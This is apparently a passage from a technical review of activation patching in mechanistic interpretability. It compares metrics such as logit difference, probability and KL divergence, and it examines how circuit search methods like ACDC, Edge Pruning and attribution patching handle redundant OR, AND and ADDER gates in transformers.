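Zhang and Nanda applied several metrics to the same denoising experiments. The table lists the attention heads detected when the corrupted prompt was ordinary text with some tokens replaced. As before, a head counts as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean. A minus sign marks heads whose clean activation lowered performance.

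| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, third name changed | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 |
| IOI, first two names changed | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Python documentation, last token position | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |
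| "Greater than" | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, −10.7 |

In the Python task, a small model with four attention layers completes a function's description with the name of its next argument. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 copy that name to the output, and every metric detected them. The logit difference also detected three first-layer heads at the position where the name first appears, but probability detected none of the three.

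In all four rows, the heads found by probability are a subset of those found by logit difference, but a longer list is not always better. Zhang and Nanda say earlier studies also found four of the heads for the "greater than" task, and head 10.4 is not one of those four.

A logit difference over many tokens also needs care. For the "greater than" task, Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all the later years and subtracted the logits of all the earlier ones. For a sentence about 1745, there are 54 later two-digit endings and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise this metric by 9 without changing any probability. Subtracting the average logit of the earlier years from the average logit of the later years would avoid the problem, as would software that keeps the mean of all logits at zero.

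In factual recall tasks, the metric changed which token position appeared important. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at every position and divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

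A large ratio supports the claim by Meng and colleagues that the model retrieves facts at the subject's last token. Measured by logit difference, that token leads only slightly under token replacement and falls behind under noise.

The nonlinearity of the softmax could explain much of this gap. The average logit difference was 6.85 on these prompts, and each prompt also served as the corrupted one for its partner, so a typical corrupted run started near −6.85. In the two-answer model, a patch that raised the logit difference by 3 would increase the probability from 0.001 to 0.02, whereas one that raised it by 6 would increase the probability to 0.30. Doubling the effect in logits would thus make the effect on probability about 15 times as large, so a peak in the logit difference looks more pronounced when measured in probability.

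### Heads that lower the right answer

Zhang and Nanda object to probability mainly because it can miss heads that lower performance, such as the two negative name movers. When they changed the third name, the average probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a negative head was a drop of 0.027, or about 90% of that probability. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022, or roughly three quarters, so the head was missed.

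When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" was already down to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither negative name mover, while the logit difference detected both.

How well probability detects negative heads also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose that a head reduces the odds of "Mary" by a factor of 4.5, or 1.5 in logits. Restoring it in a corrupted run lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to 0.007, an effect of −0.023. Corrupting it in a clean run, where the average probability was 0.48, raises the probability to 0.81, an effect 14 times as large. If the metric has to be probability, noising is therefore the better way to look for negative heads, unless the clean probability is already close to 1.

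### KL divergence

Negative heads also make it hard to judge how complete a circuit is. A circuit that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may have the same logit difference as the whole model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem and mention KL divergence as a proposed remedy, since with it any departure from the clean output registers as an error.

KL divergence also prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling when researchers average over prompts. Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, while a circuit has 6 on half of them and 2 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 4, so it appears to match the model perfectly. In the two-answer model, its KL divergence is 0.020 on the first half and 0.073 on the second.

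The same property makes KL divergence less useful for noising single components. The clean run has a divergence of 0 from itself, so noising any head can only raise it. Helpful and harmful heads both get positive scores, and the researcher needs another metric to tell them apart. Small noising effects also nearly disappear because KL divergence is flat near 0. Under denoising, the sign still helps distinguish them, because restoring a harmful head can move the output further from the clean run.

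KL divergence does not always reveal negative heads. It detected both negative name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the third name, but it detected neither when they changed the first two. They do not explain why. The floor on probability cannot be the reason, because KL divergence depends on the log probability, which can keep falling as the probability approaches zero.

The main argument against KL divergence is that it tracks changes unrelated to the task. If a patch shifts probability from "the" to "a" without changing the probability of either name, the divergence changes but the logit difference does not. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL divergence for comparing the model's full output, and prefer the logit difference for studying a specific task.

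### When damage looks like restoration

The logit difference can also give a false positive, because it can rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely, even if the right answer doesn't become more likely. Suppose the corrupted run gives "John" a probability of 0.55 and "Mary" 0.01, a logit difference of −4. A patch disrupts the model so badly that both names fall to 0.005, which makes the logit difference 0. If the clean logit difference is 4, the normalised score is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch seems to have restored half of the behaviour, even though "Mary" has become less likely.

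Damage can look like restoration only if the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. With three unrelated names, neither "Mary" nor "John" has much of an advantage, so the logit difference starts near 0 and general damage leaves it there. Many experiments, however, use corrupted prompts that favour the other answer. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), a method for finding circuits that stay the same across paraphrases, a working circuit is expected to have a negative logit difference on the corrupted prompt. The symmetric design that made noising and denoising agree in probability therefore also allows damage to look like restoration.

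Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking each answer separately. In the example, this reveals the damage, because the log probability of "Mary" falls from −4.6 to −5.3. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers alongside the logit difference in a denoising study of Qwen3-4B.

Noising needs a different check, because general damage to the clean run also brings the logit difference towards 0 and lowers the probability of "Mary", just as a successful noising patch would. If the patch has carried over information about the other answer, "John" should also become more likely, which there is no reason to expect from general damage.

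### Scores above 1 and below 0

Harmful components are a common reason for normalised scores outside the usual range. If one component adds 6 to the clean logit difference, another subtracts 2, and both contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt, then the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Patched component | Score under denoising | Score under noising |
|---|---|---|
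| Adds 6 | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | −2 / 4 = −0.5 |
| Subtracts 2 | −2 / 4 = −0.5 | 6 / 4 = 1.5 |

Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 would hide the harmful component in both directions. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that accept images read values from bar charts, does not cut off its scores. It also reports that no example had a gap between the clean and corrupted runs below 0.000001. This rules out dividing by a gap even closer to zero, but dividing by a gap of 0.01 would still multiply any change by 100.

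*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) instead discards pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. The average then describes only the prompts on which the model clearly distinguishes the two answers. Another option is to divide the average change by the average gap. If a patch raises the logit difference by 1 on each of two pairs whose gaps are 4 and 0.1, the individual scores are 0.25 and 10, which average 5.1. Dividing the averages gives 0.49.

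Dividing by a probability causes a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda examined a metric from earlier research on arithmetic that includes the change in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. Under token replacement, this metric produced an extremely sharp peak in GPT-J. They found that the divisor was usually tiny, which magnified the differences between layers. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 9, while the larger rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 1.

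### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ. Their main reason for preferring it is that a transformer adds its components' outputs together. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it cannot easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the effect of the same output depends on the starting probability. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

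A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name, here "John", raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1, whatever the other heads do. A continuous metric also gives a partial score to a head that helps without changing the top answer.

They acknowledge that the argument fails when a component's output depends on the existing logit difference, as with head 10.7, which suppresses whichever token the model already favours. The final normalisation also makes the logit difference only approximately linear. They consider the choice of metric less important for confirmatory patching, where they expect the metrics to agree on whether a whole circuit works and accept accuracy as a reasonable measure.

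*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, argues that an absolute measure such as a "simple logit difference" overlooks components that help by lowering the scores of the wrong options. "Simple logit difference" here seems to mean the change in the right answer's logit between two runs. The usual logit difference also includes the wrong answer's logit, so the objection as stated does not apply to it.

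With four options, a logit difference between the right option and one wrong option will miss a component that lowers only the other two. The study's metric compares the change in the right option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. If the other two logits each fall by 2, the average falls by 1, so the right option gains 1 relative to the average while the single-option logit difference stays the same.

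A metric based on a well-chosen pair of answers can still measure the wrong thing. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* tested prompts that ask whether a value exceeds a threshold and scored the logits of "Yes" and "No". Replacing the model's final internal state reproduced the source run's output, so the patch worked, but the Yes/No logits did not match the exactly calculated distribution. The paper attributes this mismatch to the question format and uses other prompts that ask the model to continue a sequence.

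### Long and open-ended answers

The logit difference compares two tokens, but many answers are more than one token long. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) states that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability uses tasks with one-token outputs. A common shortcut is to score only the first token, as *Beyond Patching* does for country names. This fails if both answers begin with the same token. For example, if a model splits numbers into single digits, the first-token logit difference between 120 and 125 is always 0.

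*Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores the whole answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{input}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

In teacher forcing, the model receives the earlier tokens of the answer at each step, even if it would have written different ones. Subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's gives a margin that equals the logit difference when both answers have one token. This margin can then be normalised as before. The method still needs a specific wrong answer, and it doesn't show whether the patched model would write either one.

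Sun extends KL divergence to several tokens in two ways. Next-token patching adds the divergences at each position, assuming that the model has already written the expected tokens. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of entire sequences. For two tokens, with $P$ for the intact model and $P'$ for the patched one, the joint version is

$$\text{KL}\big(P(t_1), P'(t_1)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{t_1 \sim P}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P(t_2 \mid t_1), P'(t_2 \mid t_1)\big)\Big]$$

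The second term averages over the first tokens that the intact model might write. Suppose it writes "1" with probability 0.6 and "2" with probability 0.4, "1" is the expected token, and a patch disrupts only what follows "2". Next-token patching scores this patch 0, while joint-token patching counts the disruption with a weight of 0.4. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length, so the joint version needs approximations. Sun used the next-token version to study addition in Gemma-2-2B.

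For open-ended answers, researchers can let the patched model write and then judge the text. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, patches each component while the model reads the prompt and then generates up to 4,096 tokens. Patching all the chosen components took from a few hours to about a day per model on one high-end GPU.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) measures the flip rate, the share of outputs whose classification changes after a patch. It copies activations from correct runs into hallucinated runs of the same prompt, and the reverse. Two controls test whether any correct-looking activation, or any change at all, would have the same effect, which helps separate restoration from general disruption.

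The flip rate records only whether each answer flipped, so it can make the two directions look different even when the underlying effects are equal, as in Khemais's model. A difference in flip rates is therefore weak evidence that one state is inherently harder to leave, unless a continuous measure shows the same asymmetry.

Researchers can also measure something inside the model instead of its output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring a name mover's attention to the indirect object, which would help to find the heads that control that attention. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models combine pieces of a word into one representation. It patches activations from a run in which this succeeds into one in which it fails, then measures how closely the resulting vector points in the same direction as the successful one. The score is the fraction of the original gap that the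 patch closes. Such a metric doesn't require defining a right or wrong answer, but a score of 100% would show only that the patch has restored the representation, and later layers might still not use it.

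## Automatic circuit search in each direction

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately takes 32,491 runs for each pair of prompts, and the researcher still has to decide which edges belong in the circuit. Three families of methods automate the search for a circuit. Greedy methods remove edges one at a time, mask methods train an adjustable switch for every edge, and gradient methods estimate the effect of every patch from a few runs. Most of them use noising, so they tend to miss redundant components.

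### Greedy removal and the order of testing

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which starts from the whole model and works backwards from the output.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start at the output node and choose one of the edges that lead into it.
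3. Run the model on the clean prompts with that edge corrupted, together with any edges that the search has already removed.
4. Measure the KL divergence of this run's output from the intact model's output. If corrupting the edge has raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back.

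Step 3 is noising, but unlike an ordinary noising sweep, which restores each component before testing the next, ACDC leaves removed edges corrupted. Its later tests therefore run on a partly corrupted model.

In an OR gate, the order of testing determines the result. Suppose C = A OR B, losing C raises the divergence by 1, and τ is 0.1.

| Test | A | B | C | Rise in divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
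| Corrupt the edge from A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Remove |
| Corrupt the edge from B as well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Keep |

If ACDC tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. Either way, it keeps the edge it tests last. This is better than a single-edge noising sweep, which would find neither edge, but the resulting circuit doesn't show that a second component can do the same job.

Conmy and colleagues test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. If ten heads were redundant inputs to the same node, ACDC would therefore keep only the lowest-numbered head in the earliest layer among them. They report one case in which the order changed their results.

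ACDC keeps both inputs of an AND gate, since corrupting either one breaks it. For an additive gate, the result depends on the threshold τ. In the earlier two-answer model, two components each contribute 2 to the clean logit difference of 4. Corrupting the first raises the KL divergence by only 0.07, because the divergence is flat near the clean output, and then corrupting the second raises it by a further 0.53. With τ at 0.1, ACDC would remove the first edge and keep the second, as it would for an OR gate. With τ at 0.05, it would keep both.

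On the "greater than" task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had found all 68. It was less reliable elsewhere. On two compiled Tracr models, it performed poorly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when they used zeros instead. On IOI, it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence.

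To run ACDC in the other direction, Chen and colleagues start from the corrupted run and test each edge by giving it its clean value. If the output hardly changes, the edge keeps the clean value and stays out of the circuit. Otherwise, it returns to its corrupted value and joins the circuit. This is the original algorithm with the clean and corrupted labels swapped, which turns AND gates into OR gates. The denoising version therefore includes both inputs of an OR gate, but only the last-tested input of an AND gate.

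### Learned masks

Edge Pruning, the method of *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), considers all edges at once. Each edge has a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and the receiving node reads

$$m\,z_u + (1 - m)\,z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the sending node's output in the current run and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's output close to the original, measured by KL divergence, while reducing the number of edges to a target. With edge masks alone, the method had trouble reaching very small circuits. A second set of masks, one per node, solved this by removing many edges together.

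Mask training handles OR and AND gates much as ACDC does. Suppose that each edge kept adds 0.1 to the loss and losing the gate's output adds 1. For an OR gate, the total is 0.2 with both edges, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither, so training should keep one edge. For an AND gate, the total is still 0.2 with both edges but 1.1 with only one, so both remain. Chen and colleagues note that the initial mask values determine which edge of an OR gate remains.

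On one version of IOI and on a gendered-pronoun task, Edge Pruning was competitive with ACDC and a gradient method when circuits were large, and better when they were small. It also scaled to 100,000 examples, where it was the fastest and most faithful of the methods.

### Gradients at the clean and corrupted runs

Attribution patching replaces each patch with a straight-line estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every activation. With $a$ and $a'$ as a component's clean and corrupted activations, and $Y$ as the metric, the estimates are

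$$\text{noising effect} \approx (a - a')^\top \nabla_a Y(x)$$

$$\text{denoising effect} \approx (a - a')^\top \nabla_a Y(x')$$

Both formulas use the same change in activation and differ only in the gradient, which comes from the clean run $x$ for noising and the corrupted run $x'$ for denoising.

Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, using it for denoising, and noted that it works equally well for noising. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimated that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster than patching each one.

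In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the noising formula to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP matched circuits from earlier manual work better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But its scores were poor estimates of the exact patching effects, with an $R^2$ of only 0.27 in a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP may still have done well because choosing a circuit only requires ranking the edges correctly.

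#### Saturation

The gradient on the clean run can be near zero even when patching the activation changes the metric. Suppose the metric is min(a, 1), which rises with the activation a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching it changes the metric by 1 in either direction. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the noising estimate is 0, while the gradient at a = 0 is 1, so the denoising estimate is 3.

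Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem by averaging gradients between the two runs. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps and takes a gradient at each. An edge's score is the change in the sending node's output multiplied by the average of these gradients:

$$(a - a')^\top \left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_v Y\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{5}(e - e')\big)\right]$$

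Here $a$ and $a'$ are the sending node's clean and corrupted outputs, $v$ is the receiving node's input, and $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The next table applies the idea to the saturating component, the OR gate min(A + B, 1), and the AND gate max(0, A + B − 1). A and B equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Scores are positive for helpful components, and the average is over the whole path.

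| Component | Exact noising effect | Gradient at clean run | Exact denoising effect | Gradient at corrupted run | Average along path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating component | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A in the OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A in the AND gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging corrects a bad estimate for the saturating component, but for the OR gate the clean gradient of 0 is already right, because noising A alone has no effect while B is clean. EAP-IG gives A a score of 0.5 because it moves A and B together, and for half of the path both are low enough for A to affect the output.

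The path between the two prompts is also the same from either end, so when EAP-IG averages over the whole path, direction affects only the sign of the scores. The method can find both inputs of either gate, but its scores are the same for OR and AND. With only five steps, direction still has a small effect because the sum includes the clean end of the path and omits the corrupted end. Each input then scores 0.4 in the OR gate and 0.6 in the AND gate.

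Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small were more faithful than EAP circuits on many of the six tasks they tested, although circuits chosen by exact patching sometimes beat both. They attribute EAP-IG's advantage over EAP to integrated gradients avoiding zero gradients. Judging by the OR gate, EAP-IG may also gain by measuring something other than the effect of noising a single edge.

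Averaging over blended inputs also makes KL divergence usable. On the clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of 0. The blended inputs avoid this problem. A denoising version of EAP should avoid it too, since the corrupted run's output normally differs from the clean run's.

### A second-order correction

Other researchers have tried to bring the estimates closer to exact patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways attribution patching can miss important components, and proposed the variant AtP* to address them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that earlier fixes correct for curvature at the patched component, while most of the error comes from later layers.

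Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. With $\delta$ as the change in the activation and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the estimated change is

$$\nabla_a Y^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The method computes only the matrix's product with $\delta$ (a Hessian-vector product), which takes one extra backward pass and avoids computing the whole matrix. For example, let the metric be $a - a^2/4$, with $a$ equal to 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The gradient at $a = 2$ is 0, so the first term is 0, but the second derivative is −½, so the correction is ½ × (−½) × 4 = −1, which equals the actual change.

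The correction cannot help where the metric is flat. For min(a, 1) at a = 3, the first and second derivatives are both 0. A multi-step version divides the patch into smaller steps and recalculates both terms at each. With five equal steps from a = 3 to a = 0, only the last step starts on the sloping part, so the estimated change is −0.6, when the true change is −1.

Zhang and Wang measure the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Their main comparison is with integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, which, unlike EAP-IG, keeps the other heads at their clean values.

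| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Per-head integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Too expensive |

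The five-step correction works very well on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, but still leaves errors of 40% or more on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, the one-step version more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to an activation change too large for a single Taylor step.

Curvature is probably only part of the problem there. Per-head integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. The 10-step version also had a slightly lower error than Zhang and Wang's five-step correction, which uses the same amount of compute. Zhang and Wang emphasise that their correction beats the 35-step version with less than a third of the compute. Across nine comparisons at equal compute, integrated gradients and the correction tied seven times, and the correction did better twice.

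The paper also reports that the one-step correction reduces error on attention heads by 72% to 90%. That range matches its results for median error over all heads. For the heads with the largest effects in GPT-2, error fell by only about a third.

Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with gradients and correcting only the unreliable estimates, those where the correction is large relative to the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. In GPT-2 small, this test flagged head 4.11, which ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous token head in their circuit.

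*When Attribution Patching Lies* describes denoising in its introduction, where clean activations are put into a corrupted run. However, its notation and description of the integrated-gradients baseline start from the clean activation, so the results appear to be for noising. A more accurate estimate of the noising effect would still miss a redundant component, because the exact effect of noising that component is close to zero.

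### Which search finds which gate

Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising to recover redundant components. Their AND, OR and ADDER gates follow the rules given earlier, applied to the edges into one receiving node. AND and OR gates need at least two inputs, but an ADDER gate can have just one. The next table shows which edges they claim each search recovers from a two-input gate.

| Search | AND | OR | ADDER |
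|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, with ACDC or Edge Pruning | Both | One | Both |
| Noising, with EAP | Both | None | Both |
| Denoising, with ACDC or Edge Pruning | One | Both | Both |
| Denoising, with EAP | None | Both | Both |

These results also held in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. The earlier KL example shows that the ADDER column also depends on the metric and threshold.

They also work out the smallest circuit that passes each of two tests, faithfulness and completeness. A faithful circuit works when everything else is corrupted, which requires every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. They test completeness by removing the circuit and checking how far the output moves. A complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Searching for a small, faithful circuit therefore favors discarding redundant edges.

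#### Sorting edges by comparing two circuits

Chen and colleagues run the same search in both directions and compare the resulting circuits. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR edges, removing one did little. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result partly follows from how the edges were selected, since the noising search had already discarded them. The AND result is better evidence for the labels because single-edge scores do not guarantee it.

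The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Mislabelling was acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so they assume equal sizes in their other experiments.

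Assuming that the two circuits have exactly the same number of edges forces the AND and OR groups to be equally large, whatever the model's real structure, because the number of edges found only in the first circuit must then equal the number found only in the second. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP gave fewer OR edges and Edge Pruning gave few AND or OR edges. These proportions therefore depend on the search method at least as much as on GPT-2.

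Making the two circuits equal in size also doesn't prevent mislabeled edges. According to the table above, a noising search with ACDC keeps one edge of an OR gate, while a denoising search keeps both. The method therefore labels the shared edge ADDER and only the other edge OR. It also labels one edge of each AND gate ADDER. Only EAP avoids this, because it finds none of the edges in the difficult gate.

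Finally, the labels require a fixed choice of clean prompt. If every pair in a dataset also appeared in reverse order, the noising and denoising searches would have the same objective. They should then return the same circuit, apart from random variation, and every edge would be labelled ADDER.

#### The combined search

Instead of comparing finished circuits, the search can also use both directions at once. Let $P(x)$ be the intact model's output probabilities on prompt $x$, and $P_C(x, x')$ its output on $x$ when every edge outside circuit $C$ has its value from $x'$. The combined search minimises

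$$D\big(P(x)\,\|\,P_C(x, x')\big) + D\big(P(x')\,\|\,P_C(x', x)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, with a limit on the number of edges. $D$ is a measure of distance such as KL divergence. The first term is the usual noising objective, and the second is the denoising objective.

In the combined version of ACDC, an edge stays if the rises in divergence from noising and denoising add up to at least τ. The noising test keeps every edge of an AND gate and the denoising test keeps every edge of an OR gate, so the testing order no longer matters for these gates. For Edge Pruning, the main text describes training on the combined objective, but according to the appendix the two terms can interfere, so Chen and colleagues trained noising and denoising masks separately and averaged them.

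The combined version of EAP adds the gradient scores from the clean and corrupted runs. (The printed denoising estimate has the wrong sign, but this addition requires that sign.) The sum is twice the average of the gradient scores at the two ends of EAP-IG's path. EAP-IG would therefore have been a natural baseline, but the experiments compare the combined version only with ordinary EAP.

#### Results on three tasks

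Chen and colleagues tested ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small. The tasks were IOI, "greater than" and syntactic agreement, in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves" and "Many girl insulted" with "herself". Circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges.

Removing a combined circuit did more damage, by both KL divergence and accuracy, than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP. This supports the claim about completeness, but the test is close to what the search optimised. A circuit scores well on the denoising term if corrupting its edges and keeping the rest clean makes the output resemble that of the corrupted run. The completeness test creates nearly the same mixture of clean and corrupted edges, although it differs in which values the model recomputes.

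They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and, for each pair of circuits, counted the edges that appeared in only one of them. The table shows how much lower this count was, on average, for combined circuits of 1,000 edges than for noising circuits.

| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| Greater than | 23.6 | 4.4 | 97.5 |
| Syntactic agreement | 19.7 | 5.7 | 108.2 |

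The pattern fits the theory, because under noising EAP finds no OR edges, so it makes no arbitrary choice, while ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one edge of an OR gate more or less at random. But two circuits of 1,000 edges can differ by up to 2,000 edges, so the improvement for ACDC is only about 1% of the possible range. For Edge Pruning, averaging two separately trained masks might reduce variation even if both used noising. Averaging two noising masks would test this.

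Combined circuits were more complete than noising circuits but generally only about as faithful, and both were more faithful than denoising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical. The exception was EAP, whose noising circuits were much less faithful than its combined ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to EAP missing every OR edge. The gap also fits the results of Hanna and colleagues, who improved EAP by averaging gradients over the same path.

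The edge labels on IOI partly fit the known roles of the heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The output combined the three name movers through an ADDER gate. These experiments patch only the edge from a name mover to the output, so later heads still read its clean value and have nothing to compensate for. The ADDER gate therefore need not conflict with the large negative interaction of head 9.9.

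### Benchmarks of search methods

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares searches by how faithful their circuits are at many sizes. Zhang and Wang used it to test three gradient methods. Of its two scores, CPR rewards circuits for high performance, while CMD measures how far their performance is from the intact model's, so a lower CMD is better. The last column in each group shows the five-step second-order correction.

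| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: corrected | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
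| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The corrected method beats both alternatives on both scores in five of the six settings. EAP-IG always has a higher CPR than EAP, but its CMD is worse on all three tasks for Gemma-2-2B. A CPR above 1 means that circuits outperform the whole model on average, which is possible because circuits chosen for this score keep helpful edges and can leave out harmful ones. The method's developers reported these results on the public test set, but *MIB*'s private test set is the one meant to establish the state of the art.

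Scores like these give little credit for finding redundancy. Once a circuit contains one input of an OR gate, including the other adds an edge without making the circuit more faithful. A search that recovers the whole gate can therefore rank below one that keeps a single input, especially when circuits are small.

The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the same benchmark, reports that the most effective approaches to finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. Filtering could make a circuit less complete if redundancy causes an edge's effect to be unstable. Instability also has other causes. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet that found EAP-IG unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed.

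*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied language models with few nonzero weights and found that learned masks produced much smaller circuits than gradient scores did at every level of task loss. The masks are trained to minimise the loss plus a penalty for each node, so here too, keeping a second node that does the same job as the first would add to the penalty without reducing the loss.

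## Testing a whole circuit

After a search method returns a set of heads or edges, the researcher has to check that this set can carry out the behaviour. The usual check is a faithfulness test, in which the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, corrupts everything outside the circuit at once, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This test uses noising, and the denoising alternative is to run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore only the circuit.

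### Corrupting the rest or restoring the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four ways to test a circuit by patching.
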